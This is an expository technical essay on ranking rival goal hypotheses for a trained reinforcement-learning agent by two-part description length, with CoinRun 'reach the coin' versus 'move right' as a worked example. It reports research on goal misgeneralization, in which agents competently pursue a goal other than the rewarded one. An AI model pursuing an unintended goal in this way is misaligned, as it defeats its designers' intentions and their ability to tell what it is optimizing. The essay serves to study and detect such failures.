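# Comparing rival goal hypotheses for one agent by two-part description length

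## Why one behaviour can fit two goals

CoinRun is a simple video game for training and testing artificial agents. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with pits, saws and moving enemies in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character. Only collecting the coin earns a reward, and the level ends when the character gets the coin, dies, or reaches 1,000 time steps.

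An agent that has learned the game well runs right, jumps when it has to, and picks up the coin. We could describe its goal as reaching the coin or as moving right. Since the coin is at the right end of every training level, the two descriptions predict nearly the same actions, and watching the agent play more of those levels will not show which is better. They predict different actions when the coin is somewhere else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) moved the coin, and their agents mostly ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

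One way to choose between such hypotheses for a particular trained agent is to compare their two-part scores. A hypothesis's score is the number of bits needed to state the goal plus the number needed to correct the hypothesis's wrong predictions of the agent's actions. An observer prefers the hypothesis with the lower score. The score makes sense only once we are clear about what a goal is, what it predicts, and what it means for a neural network to have one.

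### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its environment consists of states and actions. A state is the full situation at one moment, which in the game CoinRun includes where the character stands, how fast it is moving and where the saws are. An action is a move the agent can make, and CoinRun has seven, according to *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Given a state and an action, the rules of the game determine the next state, or the probabilities of various next states.

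The agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel image centred on the character, rather than the state itself. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. For a CoinRun agent, the policy is a neural network, and nobody can work out the rule by inspecting its weights.

A reward function assigns a number to each step of play. In the version of the game that Langosco and colleagues used, the number is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. A proposed goal can take the same mathematical form, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses "reward function" and "goal" as synonyms. This is convenient, but people can easily confuse the reward that trained an agent with the goal that best describes it after training.

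### The rewarded goal and the behavioural goal

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to reward become more likely in similar situations. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward only shapes the policy in this way, and that nothing guarantees the resulting policy aims at reward or at what the designers had in mind. Turner's main reason is that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and in an agent rewarded for putting away rubbish, those computations are likely to concern rubbish, not reward. One objection is that training still selects for agents that collect a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward.

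*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, which on those mazes is identical to a reward of 1 for reaching something red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might head for either. Hubinger and colleagues add that once training is over, the agent's output no longer depends on the reward function.

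The rewarded goal, which the reward function specified during training, can differ from the behavioural goal, which best describes what the trained agent does. Langosco and colleagues call them the intended objective and the behavioural objective.

More training of the same kind need not align an agent's goal with the intended one. Cobbe and colleagues trained some agents on an unlimited supply of levels. Each agent met about two million different levels, and the best of these agents solved about 98 per cent of levels that were new to them. This is strong evidence that they could dodge saws, but no evidence of whether they were seeking the coin or moving right, because the coin was at the far right of every training level.

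Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal even when a few levels distinguish it from the right one. Suppose that an agent's total reward on a level (discounted, so that later rewards count for less) always lies between 0 and 1, and that a share α of the training levels distinguishes the two goals. On the remaining levels, perfect pursuit of the wrong goal is also perfect pursuit of the right one. A policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal everywhere therefore loses nothing on those levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. In practice, training stops near the optimum, say within ε of it, so it can stop at this policy if α is no larger than ε. The theorem establishes only that this is possible. Which goal an agent actually learns depends on the biases of the network and the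 learning algorithm, which Langosco and colleagues expect to favour goals that are simpler to detect or that give more frequent feedback. "Move right" plausibly qualifies, since an agent can make progress on it at every step but can reach the coin only once per level.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one that training rewarded. The agent must be competent, so Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, count it as an ordinary loss of capability when a navigation agent got stuck and did nothing coherent after they flipped its view upside down. They also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, a condition missing from the earlier definition by Langosco and colleagues. The boundary is not entirely sharp, because the earlier definition requires that the agent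 earn low reward but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, never formally defines what counts as low.

### Why a goal predicts nothing without a planner

"Reach the coin" describes an outcome, while the record of an agent's play is a list of actions. The goal alone does not determine whether the character should jump now or two steps later, or how often it will mistime the jump. To get from the outcome to the actions, an observer has to assume a planner, which is a procedure that takes a goal and a situation and returns a probability for each available action. A simple planner for CoinRun might calculate how soon the character could reach the coin after each of the seven actions, then give most of the probability to the best action and spread a little over the rest to allow for mistakes. A goal hypothesis combines a proposed goal with a planner, because only the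 two together make predictions that can be tested against the record.

The choice of planner affects which goals fit an agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the planner as a function from rewards to policies and prove that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns the one into the other. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. If any planner is allowed, the behaviour of an excellent CoinRun player is therefore compatible with a goal of avoiding coins, or of dying as early as possible, pursued very incompetently. Behaviour is evidence about goals only when the set of possible planners is restricted. In the simplest comparison, "reach the coin" and "move right" share the same planner, so any difference in their predictions comes from the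 goals.

A planner also makes assumptions about what the agent knows. In CoinRun, the agent sees only the area around its character, so a coin can be out of view. If the coin in a test level were off screen to the left, an agent that pursued coins and had learned to expect them on the right would run right too. Those steps would not be evidence for "move right" over "reach the coin", but a planner that assumed the agent knew the whole level would count each of them against "reach the coin".

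Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. Their assumptions strongly favour the observer, since the agent maximizes a known quantity and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. In one of their examples, a medical AI of this kind chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. With the same goal, the AI could have either of two internal models of the disease that agree on everything observed so far. The two models lead to opposite treatments for new patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure.

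### Why simplicity and fit must both count

Even with the planner fixed, we can always construct a goal whose predictions match the record perfectly, so we can't choose between goals by fit alone. Hubinger and colleagues observe that even a bottle cap can have an objective of sorts, which scores 1 if its actions are the ones it in fact takes and 0 otherwise. Similarly, for CoinRun, we can list every situation in the record with the action the agent took there, and define the goal as repeating those actions. A planner that picks the highest-scoring action will then reproduce the record exactly.

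In a new level, none of the situations is on the list, so this goal scores every action zero and the prediction is a random guess among the seven actions. "Reach the coin" may have failed to predict a few recorded actions, when the agent jumped late or hesitated at the edge of a pit, but it makes a definite prediction on any level with a coin. Extending the list to cover every possible situation would require already knowing what the agent would do in each.

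The list of actions is much longer than the statement of the goal. Specifying one of seven equally likely actions takes about 2.8 bits, so 200 steps of play need roughly 560 bits for the actions alone, and each further level adds more. The statement "reach the coin" stays the same length however many levels the agent plays. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make the same observation about the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A mechanical description of that network would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the goal of winning at Go can be stated very briefly.

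Some behaviour, though, is simpler to describe without a goal. Orseau and colleagues also consider a falling stone. Saying that it "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain the parabolic shape of its path, which is easier to predict directly from Newton's laws.

Rewarding brevity alone fails too. A goal that every outcome satisfies equally is about as short as a goal can be, but under it the simple planner gives every action the same probability. Encoding the agent's record then takes nearly three bits per action. A hypothesis's score must therefore include the bits needed to correct its residual errors, the actions it fails to predict, as well as its length. An extra clause in the goal is worth adding if it saves more bits of correction than it takes to write.

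The training levels therefore do little to distinguish the two CoinRun goals. Both goals are short and both predict the record well, so their scores on those levels alone would differ only through small details, such as how many bits it takes to encode "coin" rather than "right". The goal "move to the wall" would have fitted as well, because the coin always sat next to a wall in the levels that Langosco and colleagues used for training. Large differences in score have to come from situations where the rival goals predict different actions.

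### What it means to say that the agent has a goal

On this approach, "the agent's goal" means the goal that best predicts and compresses the agent's behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar usage in *True Believers* (1981), where he argued that success in prediction justifies treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, a strategy he called the intentional stance. His counterexample was the lectern in front of him, which behaved exactly as if it desired to stay where it was. Attributing that desire did not help him predict the lectern's behaviour, because he already knew it would stay put and had chosen the desire to fit.

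None of this requires the network to represent a goal internally. Hubinger and colleagues use "optimizer" only for systems that internally search for options scoring high on an objective they explicitly represent, and they stress that a trained network need not be one. It may have only a collection of habits that together get the character to the end of the level, and "move right" could still be the best short summary of them.

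Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this kind of attribution is too strong. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system, and cannot be an objective measure of the system itself. Their example is a mouse that runs towards cheese. Its goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and it might or might not still run if it could eat the cheese only later. Each added detail gives a different goal, and they see no general way to tell such goals apart.

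Penalising longer descriptions partly solves this problem. If "reach the coin" and "reach the coin beside the wall" predict the same actions on every recorded level, the longer version adds bits without improving the predictions, so the shorter one is preferable until a new observation justifies the extra detail. In reply to the broader objection, Dennett argued that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it then predicts is an objective matter. That seems right about prediction, but it is less convincing for length, because the number of bits in a goal depends on the language used to describe it. An observer whose vocabulary has a short word for "right" and none for "coin" will start the comparison biased towards "right".

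## How the two-part score is calculated

The two-part score is L(H) + L(D|H), where H is a goal hypothesis and D is the record of the agent's actions. L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits. L(D|H) is the number of bits needed to write down the actions for a reader who already has the hypothesis and can work out its predictions.

Minimising this sum is the statistical method called minimum description length. Rissanen proposed it for time series in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978), reasoning that the number of digits needed to write down a series depends on the model one assumes produced it. Wallace and Boulton had published the first paper on a closely related method, minimum message length, ten years earlier. Grünwald reports in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that Rissanen knew of Wallace's work by 1978 but developed the idea mostly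 independently. The two schools still choose their codes differently. Wallace's codes minimise the expected length of the message under the analyst's prior beliefs, while Rissanen's later codes minimise the worst-case number of extra bits relative to whichever model turns out to fit best. Grünwald adds that the results are often similar in practice.

Curve fitting is the usual textbook example. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point but takes many bits to write down. A simpler curve that leaves some errors usually has the shortest total description. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) presents this trade-off as a mathematical version of Occam's razor.

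*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) applies the same trade-off to goals. In its example, an agent on an 8 by 8 grid should avoid lava tiles and reach a recharging tile. The agent slips into water, then visits a drying tile instead of taking a more direct route to the recharging tile. Under the goal "avoid lava and reach the recharging tile", this detour is surprising and takes many bits to encode. A longer goal adds the rule that the agent must visit a drying tile between any water and the recharging tile. This goal takes more bits to state, but it makes the detour expected. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write each goal as a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the sequence of tiles the agent visited and accepts or rejects it. They measure a goal's length by encoding the automaton's states and transitions, then search for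 the goal with the smallest sum of length and surprise.

### From probabilities to bits

A planner gives probabilities, but the score is in bits, so the observer needs a way to convert one into the other. A simplified version of CoinRun might have four actions: right, jump, left and wait. One code writes right as 0, jump as 10, left as 110 and wait as 111. This is a prefix code because no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split the string 0010110 into right, right, jump, left without separators. If we shortened "wait" to 11, the string 110 could mean either "left" or "wait, right".

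In any prefix code, the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords is at most 1, a rule called the Kraft inequality. This limits how many codewords can be short. In the example, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so shortening one codeword would mean lengthening another.

Numbers that are positive and add up to at most 1 behave like probabilities, so every prefix code implies a probability for each message. The reverse also holds. For any set of probabilities there is a prefix code in which a message of probability p has a codeword of −log₂ p bits, rounded up to a whole number. A message with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 costs 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1,000 costs about 10. (Some papers use natural logarithms and give lengths in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

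The score uses only code lengths, so nobody has to construct the code, and observers usually ignore rounding and allow fractions of a bit. An action that the planner predicts with 95 per cent confidence then adds much less than one bit to the score, even though every actual codeword is at least one bit long. If the observer did construct a code, rounding would add at most one bit to the total, because the observer could design one code for the whole record instead of joining together codewords for single actions.

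Grünwald gives two reasons for using a length of −log₂ p. First, this code is the shortest on average if the actions occur with the probabilities that the hypothesis gives them. Second, any other set of lengths would correspond to different probabilities, so an observer who used it would in effect be testing a different hypothesis from the one stated. In the worst case, the observer would keep rejecting the correct hypothesis no matter how long the record became.

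The observer must also choose the code before looking at the record, because afterwards they could always invent one that encodes the observed record as "1" and every other record as something longer. A code chosen in advance is unlikely to produce large savings by luck. Grünwald shows that at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all binary sequences of a given length can be compressed by more than k bits, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits on a series of fair coin tosses is below one in a million.

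### Why the score leaves out the environment

A record of play contains both states and actions, but L(D|H) covers only the actions. At each step, the reader knows everything the agent has observed so far and uses the hypothesis to predict the next action, so the reader needs bits only to learn which action the agent took. Orseau and colleagues likewise score an agent by the probability of its actions given its observations.

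Leaving out the states does not favour either rival. Each step contributes two factors to the probability of the whole record: the probability of the action given what came before, and the probability of the next state given the current state and the action. A goal hypothesis changes only the first factor. The environment determines the second, so encoding the states would add the same number of bits to every score. For example, in the grid world of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, wind pushes the agent down with probability 1/32 whatever the agent tries to do. Encoding a gust takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits under every goal, and those bits cancel when the observer subtracts one score from another.

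The same reasoning is routine elsewhere in statistics. Grünwald does not count the bits needed to encode the x-values when the aim is to learn how y depends on x. Monash University's *Decision Trees / Classification Trees* treats a classifier's inputs as known to both the sender and the receiver of a message, so only the outputs need encoding.

The cancellation requires a record of the agent's actions. An observer who saw only the agent's positions would have to infer whether the agent chose a downward step or a gust caused it, and the answer would depend on the proposed goal.

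If both hypotheses use the same planner, its description can also be left out. It may take thousands of bits, but it adds the same number to both scores.

### What a difference of one bit means

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data under that hypothesis. Suppose the observer gives each goal hypothesis the prior 2^(−L(H)), so that a 3-bit goal starts with a probability of 1/8 and a 4-bit goal with 1/16. The probability of the recorded actions under the hypothesis is 2^(−L(D|H)). Multiplying the two gives 2^(−(L(H) + L(D|H))), so the hypothesis's probability after seeing the data is proportional to 2^(−score).

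The goal with the lowest score is therefore the most probable under this prior. A lead of one bit corresponds to posterior odds of 2:1, 10 bits to about 1,000:1, and 20 bits to about 1,000,000:1. If the observer writes the goals in a prefix code, the Kraft inequality ensures that the priors add up to no more than 1.

These odds are only as reliable as the prior, which depends on the language the observer uses to write the goals. One could also object that there is no reason to think short goals are more likely to be true. Grünwald accepts this point and defends the preference for short hypotheses as a strategy for learning from limited data, which can work well even when the truth is complicated. Grünwald and Roos (2019) make a similar distinction in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*: a Bayesian who gives a simple model a large prior weight strongly believes in that model, or at least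 in its predictions, while someone using minimum description length may only hope that it will predict well enough.

The weaker reading, which treats scores only as description lengths, suits goal hypotheses because they need only summarise behaviour. But an observer who adopts it cannot present a 2:1 ratio as a degree of belief, because the ratio means only that one description is one bit shorter than the other.

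The prior often matters little in a long record, because the observer counts L(H) once, while L(D|H) grows with each step of play. Grünwald reports that for a wide variety of model families, any fixed code for the hypotheses is enough to identify the true one eventually, if the family contains it. A longer record does not help distinguish two goals that make identical predictions.

### Coding errors at a fixed rate

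Orseau and colleagues use a planner under which the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks evenly among the remaining actions. If ε is 5 per cent and only one of four actions is best, the predicted action has probability 0.95 and each of the other three has probability 0.05/3, or 1/60. A right prediction then adds −log₂ 0.95 = 0.074 bits to the description length. A wrong one adds log₂ 60 = 5.907 bits, about 80 times as many.

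Each prediction that changes from right to wrong adds about 5.8 bits to the score. So if one goal is 5 bits longer than another but gives one fewer wrong prediction on the same record, the longer goal has the lower score.

The rate ε must be greater than zero. If it were zero, any action the planner did not predict would have probability 0 and an infinite codelength, so one mistimed jump would rule out a hypothesis that was right on every other step.

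A more practical difficulty is that someone has to choose the error rate, and a bad choice distorts the score. Naming 100 actions outright, with four options at each step, takes 200 bits. Under the 5 per cent code, a hypothesis with 34 errors in 100 steps takes more than that, even though it was right 66 times and random guessing would have been right about 25 times. This happens because a code designed for rare errors uses many bits to record each one.

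### Coding errors at an unknown rate

Orseau and colleagues avoid choosing a rate by averaging over all possible rates. Suppose that the agent plays for T steps with A actions available, that the planner names one best action in each state, and that the hypothesis makes k errors. For a given ε, the probability of the recorded actions is

(1 − ε)^(T−k) × (ε / (A − 1))^k.

Treating every ε between 0 and 1 as equally likely, Orseau and colleagues integrate this expression over ε. The integral of (1 − ε)^(T−k) × ε^k from 0 to 1 equals 1 / ((T + 1) × C(T,k)), where C(T,k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. The factor (A − 1)^k stays in the denominator. Taking −log₂ of the result gives the codelength:

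L(D|H) = log₂(T + 1) + log₂ C(T,k) + k log₂(A − 1).

The formula also describes a message that a sender could write. The number of errors, k, is between 0 and T, so stating it takes log₂(T + 1) bits. Stating which of the T steps were errors takes log₂ C(T,k) bits. For each error, the agent took one of the A − 1 actions other than the planner's, and stating which one takes log₂(A − 1) bits. Grünwald and Roos also state a count and then the locations to encode which variables from a long list belong in a statistical model.

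If several actions are equally good for the goal, the full formula of Orseau and colleagues divides the probability of a correct prediction evenly among them. With two tied actions, encoding a correct prediction takes one extra bit.

Under this code, each additional error adds fewer bits as errors become more common. Over 100 steps with four possible actions at each step, the eighth error adds 5.1 bits and the forty-first adds 2.1.

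An observer can arrive at exactly the same total by predicting one step at a time. After t steps with k errors, the observer sets the probability of an error on the next step to (k + 1)/(t + 2), a rule that Grünwald attributes to Laplace. Before the first step this probability is one half, so the first action takes a full bit to encode even if the prediction is right. After 200 steps with 10 errors, it has fallen to 11/202, or about 5.4 per cent. A code that encodes each outcome using only an estimate from earlier outcomes is called prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential".

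A one-part code uses a whole family of hypotheses without specifying which member fits best. Averaging over ε is an example, because the message contains no value of ε. For the error rate, the one-part code and the prequential code coincide, but Grünwald and Roos note that an exact match is special to very simple models. With the same prior, averaging never takes more bits than naming the best member, because a sum of probabilities is at least as large as the largest of them.

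The score encodes the goal explicitly and averages over the error rate. Grünwald generally advises this split, with an explicit encoding for whatever one wants to choose between and a one-part code for everything else. Averaging over goals too could save bits, but the result would not identify a goal.

### A worked example

Suppose "move right" takes 3 bits to write in the observer's grammar and "reach the coin" takes 4. The game has the same four actions as before, the planner outputs one best action for each state, and the observer does not know the error rate.

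The agent first plays 200 steps on training levels, with the coin at the far right. Both goals predict the same action at every step, and both are wrong on 10 of them. Stating the number of errors takes log₂ 201 = 7.7 bits, their positions take log₂ C(200,10) = 54.3 bits, and the wrong actions take 10 × log₂ 3 = 15.8 bits, for a total of 77.8 bits under either goal. With the length of the goal itself added, "move right" scores 80.8 bits and "reach the coin" scores 81.8. The one-bit difference comes entirely from the grammar and corresponds to odds of 2:1 in favor of "move right". Another 20,000 steps of the same kind would not change it.

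The fixed 5 per cent code would have encoded these actions in 73.1 bits. It does better here because 10 errors in 200 steps is exactly 5 per cent, so an observer who doesn't know the rate in advance needs 4.7 more bits.

The observer now moves the coin and records another 100 steps. The two goals still predict the same action on 60 of these steps, perhaps because the coin lies to the right for part of the way, and different actions on the other 40. The agent departs from the shared prediction on 3 of the 60 steps. When the predictions differ, the agent does what "move right" predicts 36 times, what "reach the coin" predicts 3 times, and something else once. "Move right" therefore makes 3 + 4 = 7 errors, and "reach the coin" makes 3 + 37 = 40.

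| Bits for | "Move right" | "Reach the coin" | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 3 | 4 | none |
| 200 training steps | 77.8 (10 errors) | 77.8 (10 errors) | 400 |
| 100 shifted steps | 51.7 (7 errors) | 163.5 (40 errors) | 200 |
| Total | 132.5 | 245.3 | 600 |

On the shifted steps alone, "move right" is ahead by about 112 bits. It would still be ahead if the grammar had made "reach the coin" the shorter goal by 20 bits.

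The total difference of 113 bits corresponds to odds of about 10³⁴ to 1. These odds shouldn't be taken literally, because the calculation treats errors as independent, and a real agent that takes one wrong turn may then make a run of unpredicted moves.

The gap also depends on whether the observer uses one error rate for all steps or separate rates for the training steps and the shifted steps. The table uses separate unknown rates. If the observer instead encodes all 300 steps with one unknown rate, "move right" has 17 errors and takes 126.1 bits, "reach the coin" has 50 errors and takes 278.5 bits, and the gap in L(D|H) grows from 112 bits to 152. Separate rates penalise "reach the coin" less because they allow for an agent that pursues the coin well in training and poorly elsewhere. Either choice is defensible if the observer makes it in advance and applies it to both goals.

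"Reach the coin" still does better than uniform guessing on the shifted steps. It takes 167.5 bits, including the 4 bits for stating the goal, compared with 200 for guessing. If the agent chose its actions at random, a saving this large would occur in fewer than one in four billion records, so the hypothesis does contain information about the agent.

However, "move right" also provides most of that information. Of the 60 actions that "reach the coin" predicts correctly, 57 are on steps where both goals predict the same action. On the 40 steps where their predictions differ, "reach the coin" is right 3 times, while random guessing would be right about 10 times. Beating random guessing is therefore a weak test of a goal hypothesis, because many goals that overlap with what the agent tends to do will pass it. An observer who tested only "reach the coin" might wrongly conclude that the agent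 was trying to reach the coin but was rather bad at it.

The fixed 5 per cent code encodes the shifted steps in 48.2 bits under "move right" and 240.7 under "reach the coin". The order of the two goals is unchanged, but "reach the coin" now does worse than guessing. This is because of the assumed error rate, since a code that assumed 40 per cent errors would need only 160.5 bits.

Averaging over every error rate from 0 to 1 also has a drawback, because it includes rates at which the agent acts against the goal more often than it would by chance. A hypothesis that was wrong on all 100 shifted steps would score 165.2 bits, hardly more than "reach the coin" with its 40 errors, because being wrong every time rules out one of the four actions at each step. To avoid crediting a goal for being reliably wrong, an observer can restrict ε to values below 3/4, the error rate of a random guesser, though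 this makes the formula less tidy.

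## The language in which goals are written

In the worked example, "move right" took 3 bits and "reach the coin" took 4 because the observer's language had words for both. This hypothesis language is the vocabulary and grammar in which an observer writes goals and measures their length. Another observer could choose a different language and get different lengths for the same two goals.

### How far two languages can disagree

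A theorem limits the disagreement. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, and it depends on the programming language. Call a language universal if it can express every program a computer can run. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

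where K_U(x) is the complexity of x in U and K_V(x) its complexity in V. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, credit the result to Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin, who reached it independently in the 1960s.

The proof uses an interpreter, which is a program written in U that reads and runs programs written in V. Putting the interpreter in front of any V program gives a U program with the same output, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. An interpreter for U written in V gives the same bound in the other direction. Neither interpreter depends on x, so c can be the length of the longer one.

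The choice of language matters when comparing goals because goals are short strings. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) notes that the constant relating description lengths in LISP and Python may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. Kolmogorov, whom Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, expected description lengths in "reasonable" languages to agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. He thought this was precise enough to define the complexity of the text of *War and Peace*, but it is not precise enough to rank a 3-bit goal against a 4-bit one.

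An observer can also design a language to favour a chosen string. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes copying an existing language and changing it so that one very short program stands for a long program of the designer's choice. The new language is still universal, and the invariance theorem still holds. *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that any given sequence therefore has minimal complexity on some machine. According to *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012), the theorem's constant can be arbitrarily large in practice.

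Changing the language can change the gap between two goals' lengths by more than it changes either length. If the two interpreters are a and b bits long, moving from one language to the other can lengthen one goal by up to a bits and shorten its rival by up to b, so the gap can change by up to a + b. With interpreters of a few hundred bits, the theorem alone does not guarantee that "move right" stays ahead in the worked example, even though it leads by 113 bits. This is a worst case, and two sensible vocabularies for the same game will probably differ by much less. The theorem also does not apply to the many hypothesis languages that are not universal, such as a grammar with a dozen words for objects and directions, which cannot express every program.

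### The example in a pixel-level language

Suppose a second observer has words for the agent's actions and for the colours and positions of pixels, but none for objects. "Move right" still takes 3 bits, but "reach the coin" now takes 40 because it has to describe the patch of pixels that makes up a coin. The second observer could define "coin" in 36 bits and then write the goal in 4, as the first observer did, so the two languages differ here only by the length of that definition.

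On the 200 training steps, the actions take 77.8 bits under either goal, so the comparison depends only on how long each goal is in the chosen language. "Move right" still scores 80.8 bits, while "reach the coin" goes from 81.8 to 117.8. The odds in favour of "move right" rise from 2:1 to about 137 billion to 1, although the agent's behaviour has not changed.

Suppose instead that the agent does seek the coin, and that the error counts from the original example are swapped. On the 100 steps with the coin moved, "reach the coin" makes 7 errors and takes 51.7 bits, while "move right" makes 40 and takes 163.5. "Reach the coin" saves 112 bits by fitting better, but its statement is 37 bits longer, so its total description is 75 bits shorter.

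| Record | Lead when the goals take 3 and 4 bits | Lead when the goals take 3 and 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps only | "Move right" by 1 | "Move right" by 37 |
| All steps, agent that moves right | "Move right" by 113 | "Move right" by 149 |
| All steps, agent that seeks the coin | "Reach the coin" by 111 | "Reach the coin" by 75 |

At the same error rates, a record of about 33 steps with the coin moved, including about 13 where the two goals predict different actions, would be enough to overcome the 37-bit handicap. A 300-bit handicap would require a little over 100 steps where the predictions differ.

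### Whose language should count

The best language for writing goals depends on what the observer wants the score for. If the aim is to summarise behaviour for other people, it makes sense to use their language, because they can then state and use the goals that score as short. If the aim is to estimate which goal training probably produced, the prior should reflect how easily the network learns each goal, and human vocabulary may be a poor guide to that.

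*Scheming AIs* (2023) draws a related distinction between two kinds of simplicity in the algorithm that a trained network implements. "Re-writing simplicity" is how briefly someone could rewrite the algorithm in another language, such as a programming language, while "parameter simplicity" is how few of the network's parameters the algorithm takes up. The two could easily differ for a goal about coins. Describing a coin in pixels takes a long description, but a network that has already developed a feature for detecting coins could use that feature in a goal with few extra parameters.

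That makes the network's own features attractive as a hypothesis language, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how long a goal's description is in them. Features also change during training, so the observer would have to choose which stage of training to use. Finding a coin detector would show only that the goal had a short description in those features, since an agent could detect coins for some other reason and still run past them.

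*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) is more sceptical and argues that complexity indicates little about anything objective. One of its examples is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights every computable hypothesis by its length. AIXI is optimal only if its performance is measured using the same universal machine that AIXI uses. The paper also cites a proof that choosing the simplest policies is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning from as few examples as possible.

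This is a serious problem for L(H), the length of the goal. It doesn't affect L(D|H), the bits needed to encode the actions, because L(D|H) depends on the predictions a goal and a planner produce, not on how the goal is worded. The two goals differ by 112 bits on the shifted steps in both languages. An observer should therefore report the two parts of the score separately, and ideally score the goals in several languages chosen before looking at the record.

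It also helps to report how biased a language would have to be to reverse the result. For the coin-seeking agent, "reach the coin" wins in any language that makes it less than 112 bits longer than "move right". A reader who thinks a coin takes 60 bits to define can accept the conclusion without accepting the observer's grammar. On the training steps alone, the threshold is zero, so the result depends only on the observer's choice of language.

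### Searching a whole language of tasks

With two rivals, an observer can simply calculate both scores. Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS), the algorithm of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, looks for the best goal in an infinite set. It tries to minimise

size(task) + θ × surprise(demonstrations, given the task),

where θ sets how heavily surprise counts.

DISS represents tasks as finite automata. An automaton has a few numbered states, and each coloured tile the agent visits either moves it to another state or leaves its state unchanged. The agent completes the task if the automaton ends in an accepting state. The states serve as memory, so one can mean "wet" and another "dry". The encoding lists the number of states, which are accepting, and the transitions that change the state. Any transition not listed leaves the state unchanged and takes no bits.

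The transitions make up most of the length. In the size formula given in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2022), each transition takes the logarithm of the number of colours plus twice the logarithm of the number of states, because it consists of one colour and two states. With four colours and four states, that is 6 bits per transition.

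To calculate surprise, DISS needs a probability for each action. Its planner considers policies that complete the task with a given probability and picks the one whose actions are otherwise as unpredictable as possible, a principle called maximum causal entropy. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the episode:

- A completed task has value λ and a failed one has value 0.
- The value of an action is the average value of the situations it can lead to.
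- The value of a situation is the natural logarithm of the sum of e^(value) over the available actions.
- The probability of an action is e^(value of the action − value of the situation).

The higher the rationality parameter λ, the more reliably the modeled agent chooses actions that serve its goal. If there is no wind on the last step, an action that completes the task is e^λ times as likely as one that fails. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues fixed λ at 10, which makes the successful action about 22,000 times as likely. They got nearly identical results when they instead chose λ so that the modeled agent succeeded about four times in five.

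The word "causal" matters because the wind can make the agent slip. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) explains that a planner using ordinary maximum entropy lets an action depend on events that have not happened yet. Such a planner is too optimistic about slipping and would not expect the agent to correct its course afterwards. Tracking everything that has happened so far also makes the number of situations grow exponentially with the length of the episode. The paper therefore encodes the calculation in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph whose size grows only linearly with that length.

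### How the search uses surprise

There are infinitely many automata, and no way to adjust one gradually until it fits. DISS therefore searches by identifying what is wrong with its current guess. If the guess omits the rule about drying off, the surprising step is the wet agent's turn towards the drying tile. DISS samples a path that goes straight to the recharging tile, which counts as a success under the current guess, and relabels it as a failure. It then looks for small automata consistent with the new label, which include one with the missing rule.

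Relabelling works in the other direction too. If the agent took an action that looks too risky under the current guess, DISS can take a path that follows this action and fails, and relabel it as a success. Although the automata have no gradient, the surprise does, so DISS decides where to intervene by calculating how much the surprise would change if the alternatives at each step became slightly more or less valuable.

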